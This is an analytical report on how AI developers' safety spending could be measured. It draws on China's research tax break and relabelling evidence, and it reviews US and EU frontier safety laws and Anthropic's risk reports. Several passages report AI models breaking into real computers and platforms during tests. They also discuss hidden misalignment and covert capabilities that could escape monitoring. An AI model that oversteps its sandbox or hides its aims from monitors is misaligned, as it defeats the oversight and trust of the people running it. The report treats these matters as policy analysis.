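After its models broke into the Hugging Face platform, OpenAI expanded the automated systems that watch its models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts the extra compute at roughly 20% of the inference compute (used to run models rather than train them) being monitored, with large variation between workloads. The 20% in the pledge was a share of a different total. If the monitored work were a tenth of everything OpenAI's chips do, the monitoring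 would use about 2% of the total.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this monitoring, so the company bears the cost. That cost would grow if OpenAI ran more of the risky training that needs monitoring.

OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, at a "great cost" that it did not quantify. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that a smaller expense, the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, probably came to between $4 million and $15 million, an almost fourfold range.

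The largest sum is an initial $25 billion commitment from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company. At least $1 billion of it is due within a year of March 2026. The money is for both curing diseases and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research, and OpenAI did not give the split when it described the commitment. The money also belongs to a charity, so adding it to the developer's own research budget would mix two organisations' accounts.

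OpenAI described the pledge in its answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers. The survey asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff work mainly on safety research, and told them to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said "10+", all on product safety. Anthropic's prospectus probably doesn't give a figure either.

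The survey is voluntary, and companies may be wary of it because the institute campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that four of the nine companies did not respond and that the grades are based largely on public material. Still, the three large US developers that answered did not provide a headcount, which is about the easiest safety figure a company could produce.

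### The call for a third, and estimates from outside

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors urged large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. The figure is a judgement about priorities, not the result of a calculation. It applies to the whole current research budget and covers ethical use as well as safety, whereas OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, to be used for controlling future systems.

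Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. That figure covers the whole field, including universities, so it is weak evidence of how a company uses its chips.

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used an AI model to classify each title as safety-related or not, then fitted a trend for each company. The share of safety work was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, which contradicts the companies' reputations among people who work on AI safety.

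The result is fragile. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Finke's post pointed out that the count left out a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, which would make Anthropic's share look too low. Another objected, more damagingly, that developers publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable. A company that published every safety paper and kept everything else secret would score 100%. Finke accepts that the method counts a short post and a major project equally, and suggests weighting by the number of authors, but this would still miss unpublished research.

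Staff numbers are better in principle, because a company's payroll has to include all its employees. But they can mislead about computing power, as the Superalignment team's experience showed. A headcount would include the same 25 researchers whether they had a fifth of the company's computing power or none.

### Work that makes a model both safer and more useful

In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress".

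One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop it to make models follow human wishes, and it became key to the first successful AI assistants. In his other example, work on capabilities helped safety. Developers built models that reason step by step in writing because such models solve harder problems, and they can now read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

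Sorting the spending by motive would therefore count the first as safety and the second as ordinary research, although both served both purposes. The Superalignment team's spending would be hard to classify for the same reason. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human, and such a system could probably do other AI research too.

Pachocki's view is probably correct, but it is also convenient for developers, because it lets them count almost any research as safety. A rule could avoid this by letting them count only research they would not have done anyway to sell their products. That measure comes closest to what the public wants to know, but no auditor can check what a developer would otherwise have done.

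*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examines the tests that researchers use to show progress on safety. Ren and colleagues suspected that scores on some of these tests rise simply because models become more capable. They ran dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined each model's results into a single capability score. Then they calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability.

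Scores on several widely used tests, including one of truthfulness and one of ethical judgement, closely tracked capability, while scores on others, such as tests of social bias, did not. More capable models were rated less safe on a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, because they knew more. Results also depended on the formula used. Of two standard measures of whether a model knows how likely it is to be right, one rose almost in step with capability and the other was hardly related to it.

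Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should aim at improvements that are separable from general capability. That rule seems right for spending figures, which are supposed to show what a developer did about safety beyond making a better product. A model that makes fewer false statements is safer to use, whatever caused the improvement, but gains that come with any larger model are not evidence of a separate safety effort.

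The study measured test scores, not budgets, and a company has to record its spending before it knows how the research will turn out. But the problem also affects outside ratings. The 2026 AI Safety Index uses four sets of safety benchmarks to grade current harms, and if scores on any of them rise with capability, a developer can improve its result by training a bigger model.

### One budget, three percentages

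A hypothetical developer spends $12 billion a year on research, including $240 million on dedicated safety research, $360 million on testing and safeguards, and $1.8 billion on training that makes its models both safer and more useful. It could honestly report its safety share as 2% if it counts only the dedicated research, 5% if it adds testing and safeguards, or 20% if it also adds the dual-purpose training.

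Suppose that in the second year the developer halves its dedicated safety research and spends an extra $1.2 billion on the dual-purpose training because customers like the results.

| What counts as safety | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated research only | $240 million (2%) | $120 million (0.9%) |
| Plus testing and safeguards | $600 million (5%) | $480 million (3.7%) |
| Plus dual-purpose training | $2.4 billion (20%) | $3.48 billion (27%) |
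| All research | $12 billion | $13.08 billion |

Under the broadest definition, the safety share rises by a third, even though research aimed only at safety falls by half. A developer could conceal this cut without making a false statement by publishing a single percentage based on the broadest definition. Publishing the three amounts separately would reveal it.

A required minimum share would give the developer another reason to conceal how much it actually spends on safety. To reach the one-third that Bengio and Hinton want, it would need to spend $4 billion on safety in the first year, $1.6 billion more than it spends under even the broadest definition. It could pay for new safety work, or it could reclassify $1.6 billion of other research that arguably makes models safer, much as Chinese firms relabelled ordinary costs as research when a tax break depended on how much research they reported.

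## China's tax break for research spending

For about twenty years, Chinese companies have faced that choice between doing more research and relabelling other spending as research. Under the government's InnoCom programme, a company that reports research spending above a set percentage of its sales can pay a much lower rate of corporate income tax. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses official tax records to estimate that, among large manufacturers that raised their figures to qualify, about three-quarters of the reported research was real.

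### The thresholds and the reward

Before 2008 the research spending threshold was 5% of sales for every company, and a domestic company that qualified paid tax at 15% instead of 33%. Foreign-owned companies already paid between 15% and 24%, so they had much less to gain. In 2008 the government gave domestic and foreign companies a common rate of 25%, kept the 15% rate for companies that qualified, and made the threshold depend on company size. In 2016 China's Ministry of Science and Technology replaced the 2008 certification rules with the *高新技术企业认定管理办法*, which lowered the threshold for the smallest companies.

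| Annual sales | Before 2008 | From 2008 | From 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 million yuan (about $8 million) | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Over 200 million yuan (about $30 million) | 5% | 3% | 3% |

Companies must also meet other conditions, such as earning at least 60% of their sales from high-tech products, and submit a special audit of their research spending. Officials have discretion over some of these conditions, because "high-tech" is loosely defined, but not over the percentage.

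The line matters because the lower rate applies to all of a company's profit. A hypothetical company with sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million pays 7.5 million in tax if it spends 8.7 million on research, or 2.9% of sales. If it spends 9 million, or 3%, and meets the other conditions, it pays about 4.5 million. The last 300,000 yuan of research saves it about 3 million yuan in tax that year. Economists call a jump like this a notch.

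### Firms just above the line

Chen and colleagues had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011, and a government survey covering 2006 and 2007. Only 8% of the firms in the tax records reported any research, and half of those spent less than about 1.5% of sales on it.

Without a reward for reaching a threshold, the number of firms at each research share should fall smoothly as the share rises, because few firms do a lot of research. In the 2011 records, the number jumped at 3%, 4% and 6%, and each size group had a single jump at its own threshold. In the survey from before the reform, the only jump was at 5%.

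Large foreign-owned companies provide the best evidence that the tax break caused this clustering, known as bunching. Before 2008, the programme offered them little, and they did not bunch at any level. After the reform raised their ordinary tax rate, they bunched at 3%.

Chen and colleagues estimated how much the programme raised reported research by fitting a smooth curve to the firms well away from each threshold and using it to predict what the rest would have reported without a tax break. In 2011, large firms in the affected range reported about 25% more research than predicted, medium firms 17% more and small firms 10% more. About half of the large firms within reach of their threshold and 80% of the small ones stayed below it, probably because they could not meet the other conditions or found the process too expensive.

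### How administrative costs gave the relabelling away

Chinese accounting standards classify research as an administrative expense, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment. A company can relabel a manager's salary as research without changing its total administrative expenses, and an auditor may struggle to notice. But the change shows up in the accounts, because the company's other administrative costs fall by the same amount.

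Chen and colleagues found an abrupt drop in administrative costs other than research at every threshold. Among large firms, these costs fell at the 3% threshold by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to report. The drops for small and medium firms were 1.4% and 1.3% of sales. Firms showed no drop at the thresholds for other size groups, so the pattern can't be explained by something common to all firms that spend, for example, 4% of sales on research.

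There are innocent explanations for part of the drop. The tax break may have led some companies to count research they had previously recorded as general administration, or to cut office costs to pay for laboratories. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that such explanations accounted for a quarter of the drop, and their main estimates barely changed. A much larger share would presumably affect the estimates more.

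The firms did not appear to understate their sales to raise their research share, or overstate them to reach a size group with a lower threshold. One likely reason is that China's tax authority holds the invoices that a firm exchanges with its customers and suppliers, so it can check sales and purchases against the other party's records, but nobody outside the firm has a record of how much time its managers spend on research.

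### How much of the research was real

Firms that chose to qualify differed from those that didn't, so the drop in administrative costs doesn't measure relabelling directly. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm weighs real research, which costs money but makes the firm more productive later, against relabelling, which has little downside in small amounts but becomes riskier as the amount grows. They fitted the model to large firms, which do more than 80% of the research.

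On average, 24.2% of the research that qualifying firms reported was relabelled. The share was about 4% at the tenth percentile and 42% at the ninetieth, and the firms with the fewest worthwhile research projects relabelled the most. Real research also rose by about 16% at the median qualifying firm. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling real research raises a firm's productivity by 9%, and that the programme raised the productivity of the average firm in the affected range by 0.8%.

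The growth in a reported figure can be much more misleading than its level. If the invented company reports 9 million yuan of research and 24% of that is relabelled spending, its real research is 6.8 million. If the programme raised its real research by 16%, it would have spent about 5.9 million without it. Its reported research has therefore risen by 3.1 million yuan, of which only about 1 million is new work. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that roughly two-thirds of the increase was relabelling, even though three-quarters of the total was real.

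Whether the programme was worth its cost depends on how much one firm's research helps others. Chen and colleagues calculate that if it doesn't help them at all, the programme made the country slightly worse off, almost entirely because of the effort spent on certification and relabelling. If it helps as much as some other studies suggest, the programme was worthwhile despite the relabelling.

### Other schemes, and the effect of checking

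In their review *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, Rao and Simcoe consider the Chinese estimate a likely upper bound for countries with weaker incentives and stronger audits. They cite a similar test by Agrawal and colleagues, who found no clear sign of relabelling among small firms in Canada. This is somewhat reassuring, though the test may have missed a small amount of relabelling.

China's research grants had a worse record than its tax break. *The Misuse of China's R&D Subsidies* (Boeing and Peters, 2024) estimated that 42% of the companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen that received grants from 2001 to 2011 spent the money on something other than research. These companies received 53% of the funds. Without misuse, the grants would have increased research spending more than twice as much as they did.

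The misuse rate fell from 81% in 2001 to 18% in 2011. The fall was clearest after 2006, when the government began barring offenders from national research projects for three years and naming them publicly. Other things changed over that decade, but the timing fits the view that firms respond to the risk of getting caught.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, publishes estimates of how much of its research tax relief goes to incorrect or fraudulent claims. These estimates cover more than relabelling. According to the BBC's *Error and fraud in business tax schemes cost £4.1bn*, critics say some claimants did no research at all.

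HMRC first estimated the rate of error and fraud in R&D claims for 2020–21 at 3.6%. After overhauling its method to include detailed checks of claims it had already paid, it raised the estimate for the same year to 16.7%, according to BDO's *HMRC estimates error and fraud accounts for over £1bn of R&D claims*. A low estimate of misreporting is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless someone has properly checked a sample of claims.

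HMRC also hired 300 staff and tightened its rules. The rate fell from 17.6% in 2021–22 to 9.9% in 2022–23, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025), and to 6.4% in 2023–24, according to the accountancy firm Azets. The National Audit Office, which audits the UK government, still considered the problem serious enough to qualify its opinion on HMRC's accounts for 2025–26.

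Much of this was probably due to confusion. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* notes that fewer than 10% of the claims HMRC checked at random showed signs of fraud, and warns that heavy checking can discourage companies with genuine research from claiming. Both points would apply to safety spending, where honest people disagree about what counts.

China has kept its tax break and checks claims in several ways. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Notice on high-tech enterprise accreditation and management in 2026* (2026) requires applicants to submit an auditor's report on three years of research spending and explain any difference between their application and their tax return. A company that files a false application loses its high-tech status, repays the tax it saved and gets a bad credit record. The auditor must have been in business for more than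 three years with a clean recent record, and is responsible for the truth of the report.

### A reported figure and a rewarded threshold

Before 2008, large foreign-owned companies in China reported their research spending, and their figures did not bunch. Their position was similar to that of a developer that publishes its safety spending when nothing depends on the figure. Bunching began when the government gave the companies a reason to report one particular number. The earlier lack of bunching shows that they weren't aiming at a target, but not that their figures were accurate.

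A rule that made AI developers report their safety spending, without setting a minimum, would put them in roughly that position. That could change if a regulator offered lighter supervision to developers that spend more than a fifth of their research budget on safety, or if a rating firm gave them extra points. Even the one-third that Bengio and Hinton proposed could become a threshold if journalists and investors started asking which developers had reached it.

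Without such a threshold, a company's reputation would probably improve a little with each extra percentage point. This is closer to an ordinary research tax credit, which pays a company for every extra dollar it spends on research. Chen and colleagues simulated replacing InnoCom with a credit of this kind. If firms relabelled nothing, the credit produced real research far more cheaply than InnoCom. If they relabelled 24% of their reported research, the credit cost the government about 1.7 times as much as InnoCom for the same real increase, and most of the reported increase was relabelling. They expect more relabelling under a credit because tax officials would have to spread their audits over every firm that does research, whereas InnoCom lets them concentrate on the firms that apply.

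Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so there should be few enough to audit thoroughly, but nobody has the job of checking their safety spending. China's tax authority can compare an application with invoices and tax returns, and can reclaim the money. The SEC has no other records to check safety spending against, and a company's auditor would have no official definition to apply. The lack of a definition was also a problem with OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power.

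A Chinese company can calculate how much tax it would save by reaching the research spending threshold, but an AI developer can only guess what it would gain from reporting a better safety figure. That should make developers less willing to take legal risks. Relabelling might still be common even if the reward were small, because a developer that counts dual-purpose training as safety work may not be breaking a rule, unlike a Chinese company that books a manager's travel as research.

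Only part of the method Chen and colleagues used to find relabelling would work for AI. Detecting bunching takes data on thousands of firms, and there are too few frontier developers. Comparing related costs works for a single company, provided it publishes them. A developer could report its safety spending next to the budgets it would be most likely to relabel as safety, such as general model training, product engineering, and legal and policy staff. If safety spending rose by $1 billion in a year when general training fell by $1 billion, investors could ask whether any chips or people had moved to safety work. The shift might be real, as it may have been for some of the Chinese firms.

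Chen and colleagues used productivity data to check that the remaining research behaved like research. There is also no equivalent data for safety, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whatever a developer spent.

A required share of revenue is also harder to meet when sales grow quickly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a company whose sales turn out unexpectedly high may relabel costs as research to stay above the threshold. AI developers' sales can multiply within a year, so a developer that had to spend a fixed share of revenue on safety might need to triple its safety budget in that time, faster than it could sensibly hire. Measuring the share over three years, as China does, would ease the pressure. Reporting the dollar amount as well would show whether a falling share reflected lower safety spending or higher sales.

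## Frontier safety laws and developers' own risk reports

No law requires an AI developer to report what it spends on safety, but several now require the largest developers to report on catastrophic risk. Regulators receive much of the detail in confidence, so investors who want to know how much risk remains must rely mostly on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic's Risk Reports are the fullest example.

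### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

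Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for large developers. They must publish a framework of their own rules for managing catastrophic risk, post a report on their websites before releasing a new frontier model, and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

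The report for each new model must include the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The developer also sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of models it uses internally, every three months unless it proposes another reasonable schedule.

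Investors can read the frameworks and model reports but not the quarterly summaries or incident reports, because the law exempts the latter two from public-records requests, according to Plural Policy. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers removed internal models from the public part of the bill before passing it. Developers run their most capable models internally first, so the confidential reports may contain the earliest warnings.

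SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is roughly what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

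New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally defined large developers by computing power, but an amendment replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Large developers must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of identifying it. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that private citizens can't sue under the Act.

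*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will be able to write further rules. If that power covers something like safety spending, New York's law would be the easiest of the state laws to extend to it.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Act applies the same revenue test as the other two laws and, like them, requires public reports on new models. It is the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

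The auditors will test whether a developer follows its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer that sometimes breaks strict rules could therefore get a worse audit result than one that always follows weak rules. The laws rely on developers' own rules partly because companies wrote voluntary frameworks first, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for the laws.

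President Trump ordered agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a much stricter approach, under which a Department of Energy programme would test advanced models before release. Congress had apparently adopted neither approach by late 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argued in July 2026 that the three states had in effect created a national framework anyway.

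### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

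Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework, and they send a model report before putting a new model on the European market. They update the report for their most capable models at least every six months. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. In the model report, the developer must explain why the risks remaining after its precautions are acceptable. No US state requires anything as close to a statement of residual risk. However, only the AI Office is guaranteed to see the report, because the developer publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

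The Act let the Commission start fining these developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue in all four quarters, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also fine developers for giving it misleading information in response to a request. Unlike California's law, the code has no general ban on misleading the public.

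### How Anthropic grades its remaining risk

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said it expected to publish a new one every three to six months. The reports assess the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. For each threat, Anthropic describes how a disaster could happen, what its models can do and what precautions it takes, then grades the remaining risk.

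| Threat | February 2026 grade | By August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models sabotaging the organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI automating research and speeding it up dangerously | Very low | Low |
| Small groups making known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | February's grade corrected to low |
| Better-resourced groups making new weapons of this kind | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Threshold for extra precautions rewritten |

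Anthropic also separates marginal from absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its models add to the danger from other developers. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The distinction matters because a developer's marginal risk can fall when its rivals become more reckless, even if its own precautions stay the same.

These grades use "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, so the grades don't measure risk against California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Anthropic addresses the legal definition in separate documents. An investor could therefore see "very low" in one document and a higher grade in another, and this would not necessarily be a contradiction.

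The second report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. In it, Anthropic argues that known forms of misalignment (models acting on goals their developer would reject) do little expected harm. It considers hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly very unlikely, because testing and experience with earlier models would probably have revealed it. Hidden misalignment that appears only in rare circumstances is harder to rule out, but Anthropic argues that its expected harm is low and that the safeguards would probably limit the damage. Much of this argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to pursue a harmful plan without leaving traces in their written reasoning or actions.

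Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if that one were false. It also raised its overall risk grade from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments "likely still support" a grade of "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the change to reflect uncertainty after its models broke into real computers during tests. The grade therefore combines the size of the risk with Anthropic's confidence in its estimate.

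The incident in The Next Web's headline led Anthropic to correct its earlier report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later used a model to scan the messages people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

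Anthropic had not considered these platforms when it wrote the February report. It now says this gap makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Outsiders could not have found the mistake by reading that report, because neither the grade nor the argument included the missing fact.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through the August claims one by one. He was sceptical about the reports at first but now thinks they reveal a good deal that Anthropic did not have to disclose. His main objection is that Anthropic rules out eight specific routes to disaster and treats this as ruling out nearly all others. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model, because it noticed that models could reach the internet in its own cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI's incident prompted it to look.

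### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It called several of the supporting claims weak, and said it was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

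METR's review of the February report's section on automated research was harsher. METR found that the staff survey Anthropic used as evidence showed little about the level of risk, because it had too few respondents and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted that rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

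An auditor who thought a company's profit figure was probably right, but found the records behind it inadequate, would not give the accounts a clean opinion. METR similarly agreed with the report's conclusion but found its evidence thin. A reader told only that METR agreed would miss the second judgement, which is more useful because the next report might reach its grade on equally thin evidence, with no outside support.

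The terms of these reviews also differ from those of a financial audit. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For a later review, METR had much more access, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

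That later review is the most relevant to investors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November, two weeks before the shares began trading. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Three days before the review was published, Anthropic had added a warning to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" a threshold of this kind. The two statements may concern different thresholds, so they don't necessarily conflict, but an investor would still want to know about METR's assessment.

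Preparing for a review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic found the fourth break-in by its models only while collecting transcripts to share with METR, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company's first search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, but it had not requested one for the August report. Anthropic did have Mythos 5, one of its own models under review, compare a draft with internal messages and documents. The model's review took 24 minutes. It described the section as largely faithful but objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents.

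### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their reporting mainly around individual models and thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. With each major model, OpenAI publishes a system card explaining which levels it treats the model as having reached and which safeguards it has added. In July 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

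Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and earlier alert thresholds that prompt closer study. In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate report alongside Gemini 3 Pro on how the model compared with each level.

These documents describe a model's capabilities in more detail than the risk that remains after safeguards. Companies publish them when they release a model, so a model used only internally may not get one. Periodic reports can cover unreleased models. Anthropic's August report included one, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than anything the company was selling. But periodic reports go out of date. When Anthropic's shares began trading, its latest company-wide assessment described models from four months earlier.

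### Words, thresholds, numbers and arguments

A verbal grade such as "low" lets an investor see whether a company thinks its risk is rising, but not how large that risk is. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. For the $50 trillion disaster imagined earlier, "very low" could mean an expected loss of $500 billion (a 1% chance) or $500 million (a 0.001% chance). There is also no reason to think that "low" at Anthropic means the same as "low" at another company.

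An investor who knows which threshold a model has crossed can see which precautions the developer's own rules now require, and so learn something about future costs and delays. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model had crossed one threshold because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but had not crossed the next because it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

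But a developer can change its own threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups. Since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says the change tracks the threat better, and Mowshowitz finds the new focus reasonable but too narrow. By August, Anthropic thought its models might significantly help such groups, but the models did not meet the new definition. An investor who saw only "not crossed" would not know that the models might have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months.

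Investors would find a numerical probability most useful, because they could multiply it by a loss, compare companies or negotiate an insurance premium. No frontier developer appears to publish one for its own models. When Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3 of its policy, it promised reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February summary gives only verbal grades. One reason for caution is that self-estimated risk is hard for outsiders to check, as banks' reports of their own trading risk have shown.

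Anthropic's chain of claims is a structured safety argument, often called a safety case. Few shareholders will read all 186 pages, but an analyst can hire someone to read them, look for the weakest claim, and work out how a new incident affects the conclusion. For instance, the internet access that went unnoticed counts against any claim that relies on Anthropic's monitoring. With only a grade or a probability, the analyst would have no specific claim to reassess after such an incident. Analysts can also check an argument before a disaster happens, which is useful because they can hardly ever test a low probability of catastrophe against events.

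### Scores, late reports and enforcement

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025 and gave them scores between 8% and 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of quantitative limits on acceptable risk. SaferAI graded the companies' plans, so a low score doesn't show that a company's models are dangerous, but it means that an auditor would have little to check the company's compliance against.

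Developers have also published safety documents late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety document for it, and 60 British members of parliament later accused the company of breaking an international pledge. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies were relying on voluntary commitments at the time. SB 53 now requires a report for each new frontier model, so the remaining dispute would be over which models count as frontier models.

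In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first well-known accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. No penalty appears to have followed. Because developers write their own rules, they can leave the wording ambiguous, and a regulator seeking a fine then has to argue about what the developer meant.

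### When a safety claim becomes a securities claim

A safety report can also expose a developer to lawsuits from shareholders. Rule 10b-5, the main federal ban on securities fraud, applies to public statements that investors can be expected to rely on, which can include a blog post, a system card or a Risk Report. An investor who sues must show that the statement was materially false or misleading, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that the investor lost money as a result. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously".

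The clearest precedent is the SEC's case against Boeing. After the first crash of a 737 MAX in 2018, Boeing said in a press release that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, Boeing already knew that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

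Suppose a listed AI developer graded its biological risk "very low" and its shares fell after it revealed a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Investors would find the grade difficult to challenge in court because it is an opinion. They would look for a factual statement supporting it, such as a claim that the filters ran on all traffic. A fraud claim would also require more than a mistake, so it would probably fail if the company had simply overlooked the platforms, as Anthropic says it did. If the same false statement had been in a prospectus, buyers in the offering would not have to prove intent.

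Promises about future conduct are even harder to sue over, because a company can usually change its mind if it meant the promise when it made it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the lead author on Anthropic's rewritten policy, acknowledges that readers could easily get the impression that earlier versions bound the company to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which would help it in court.

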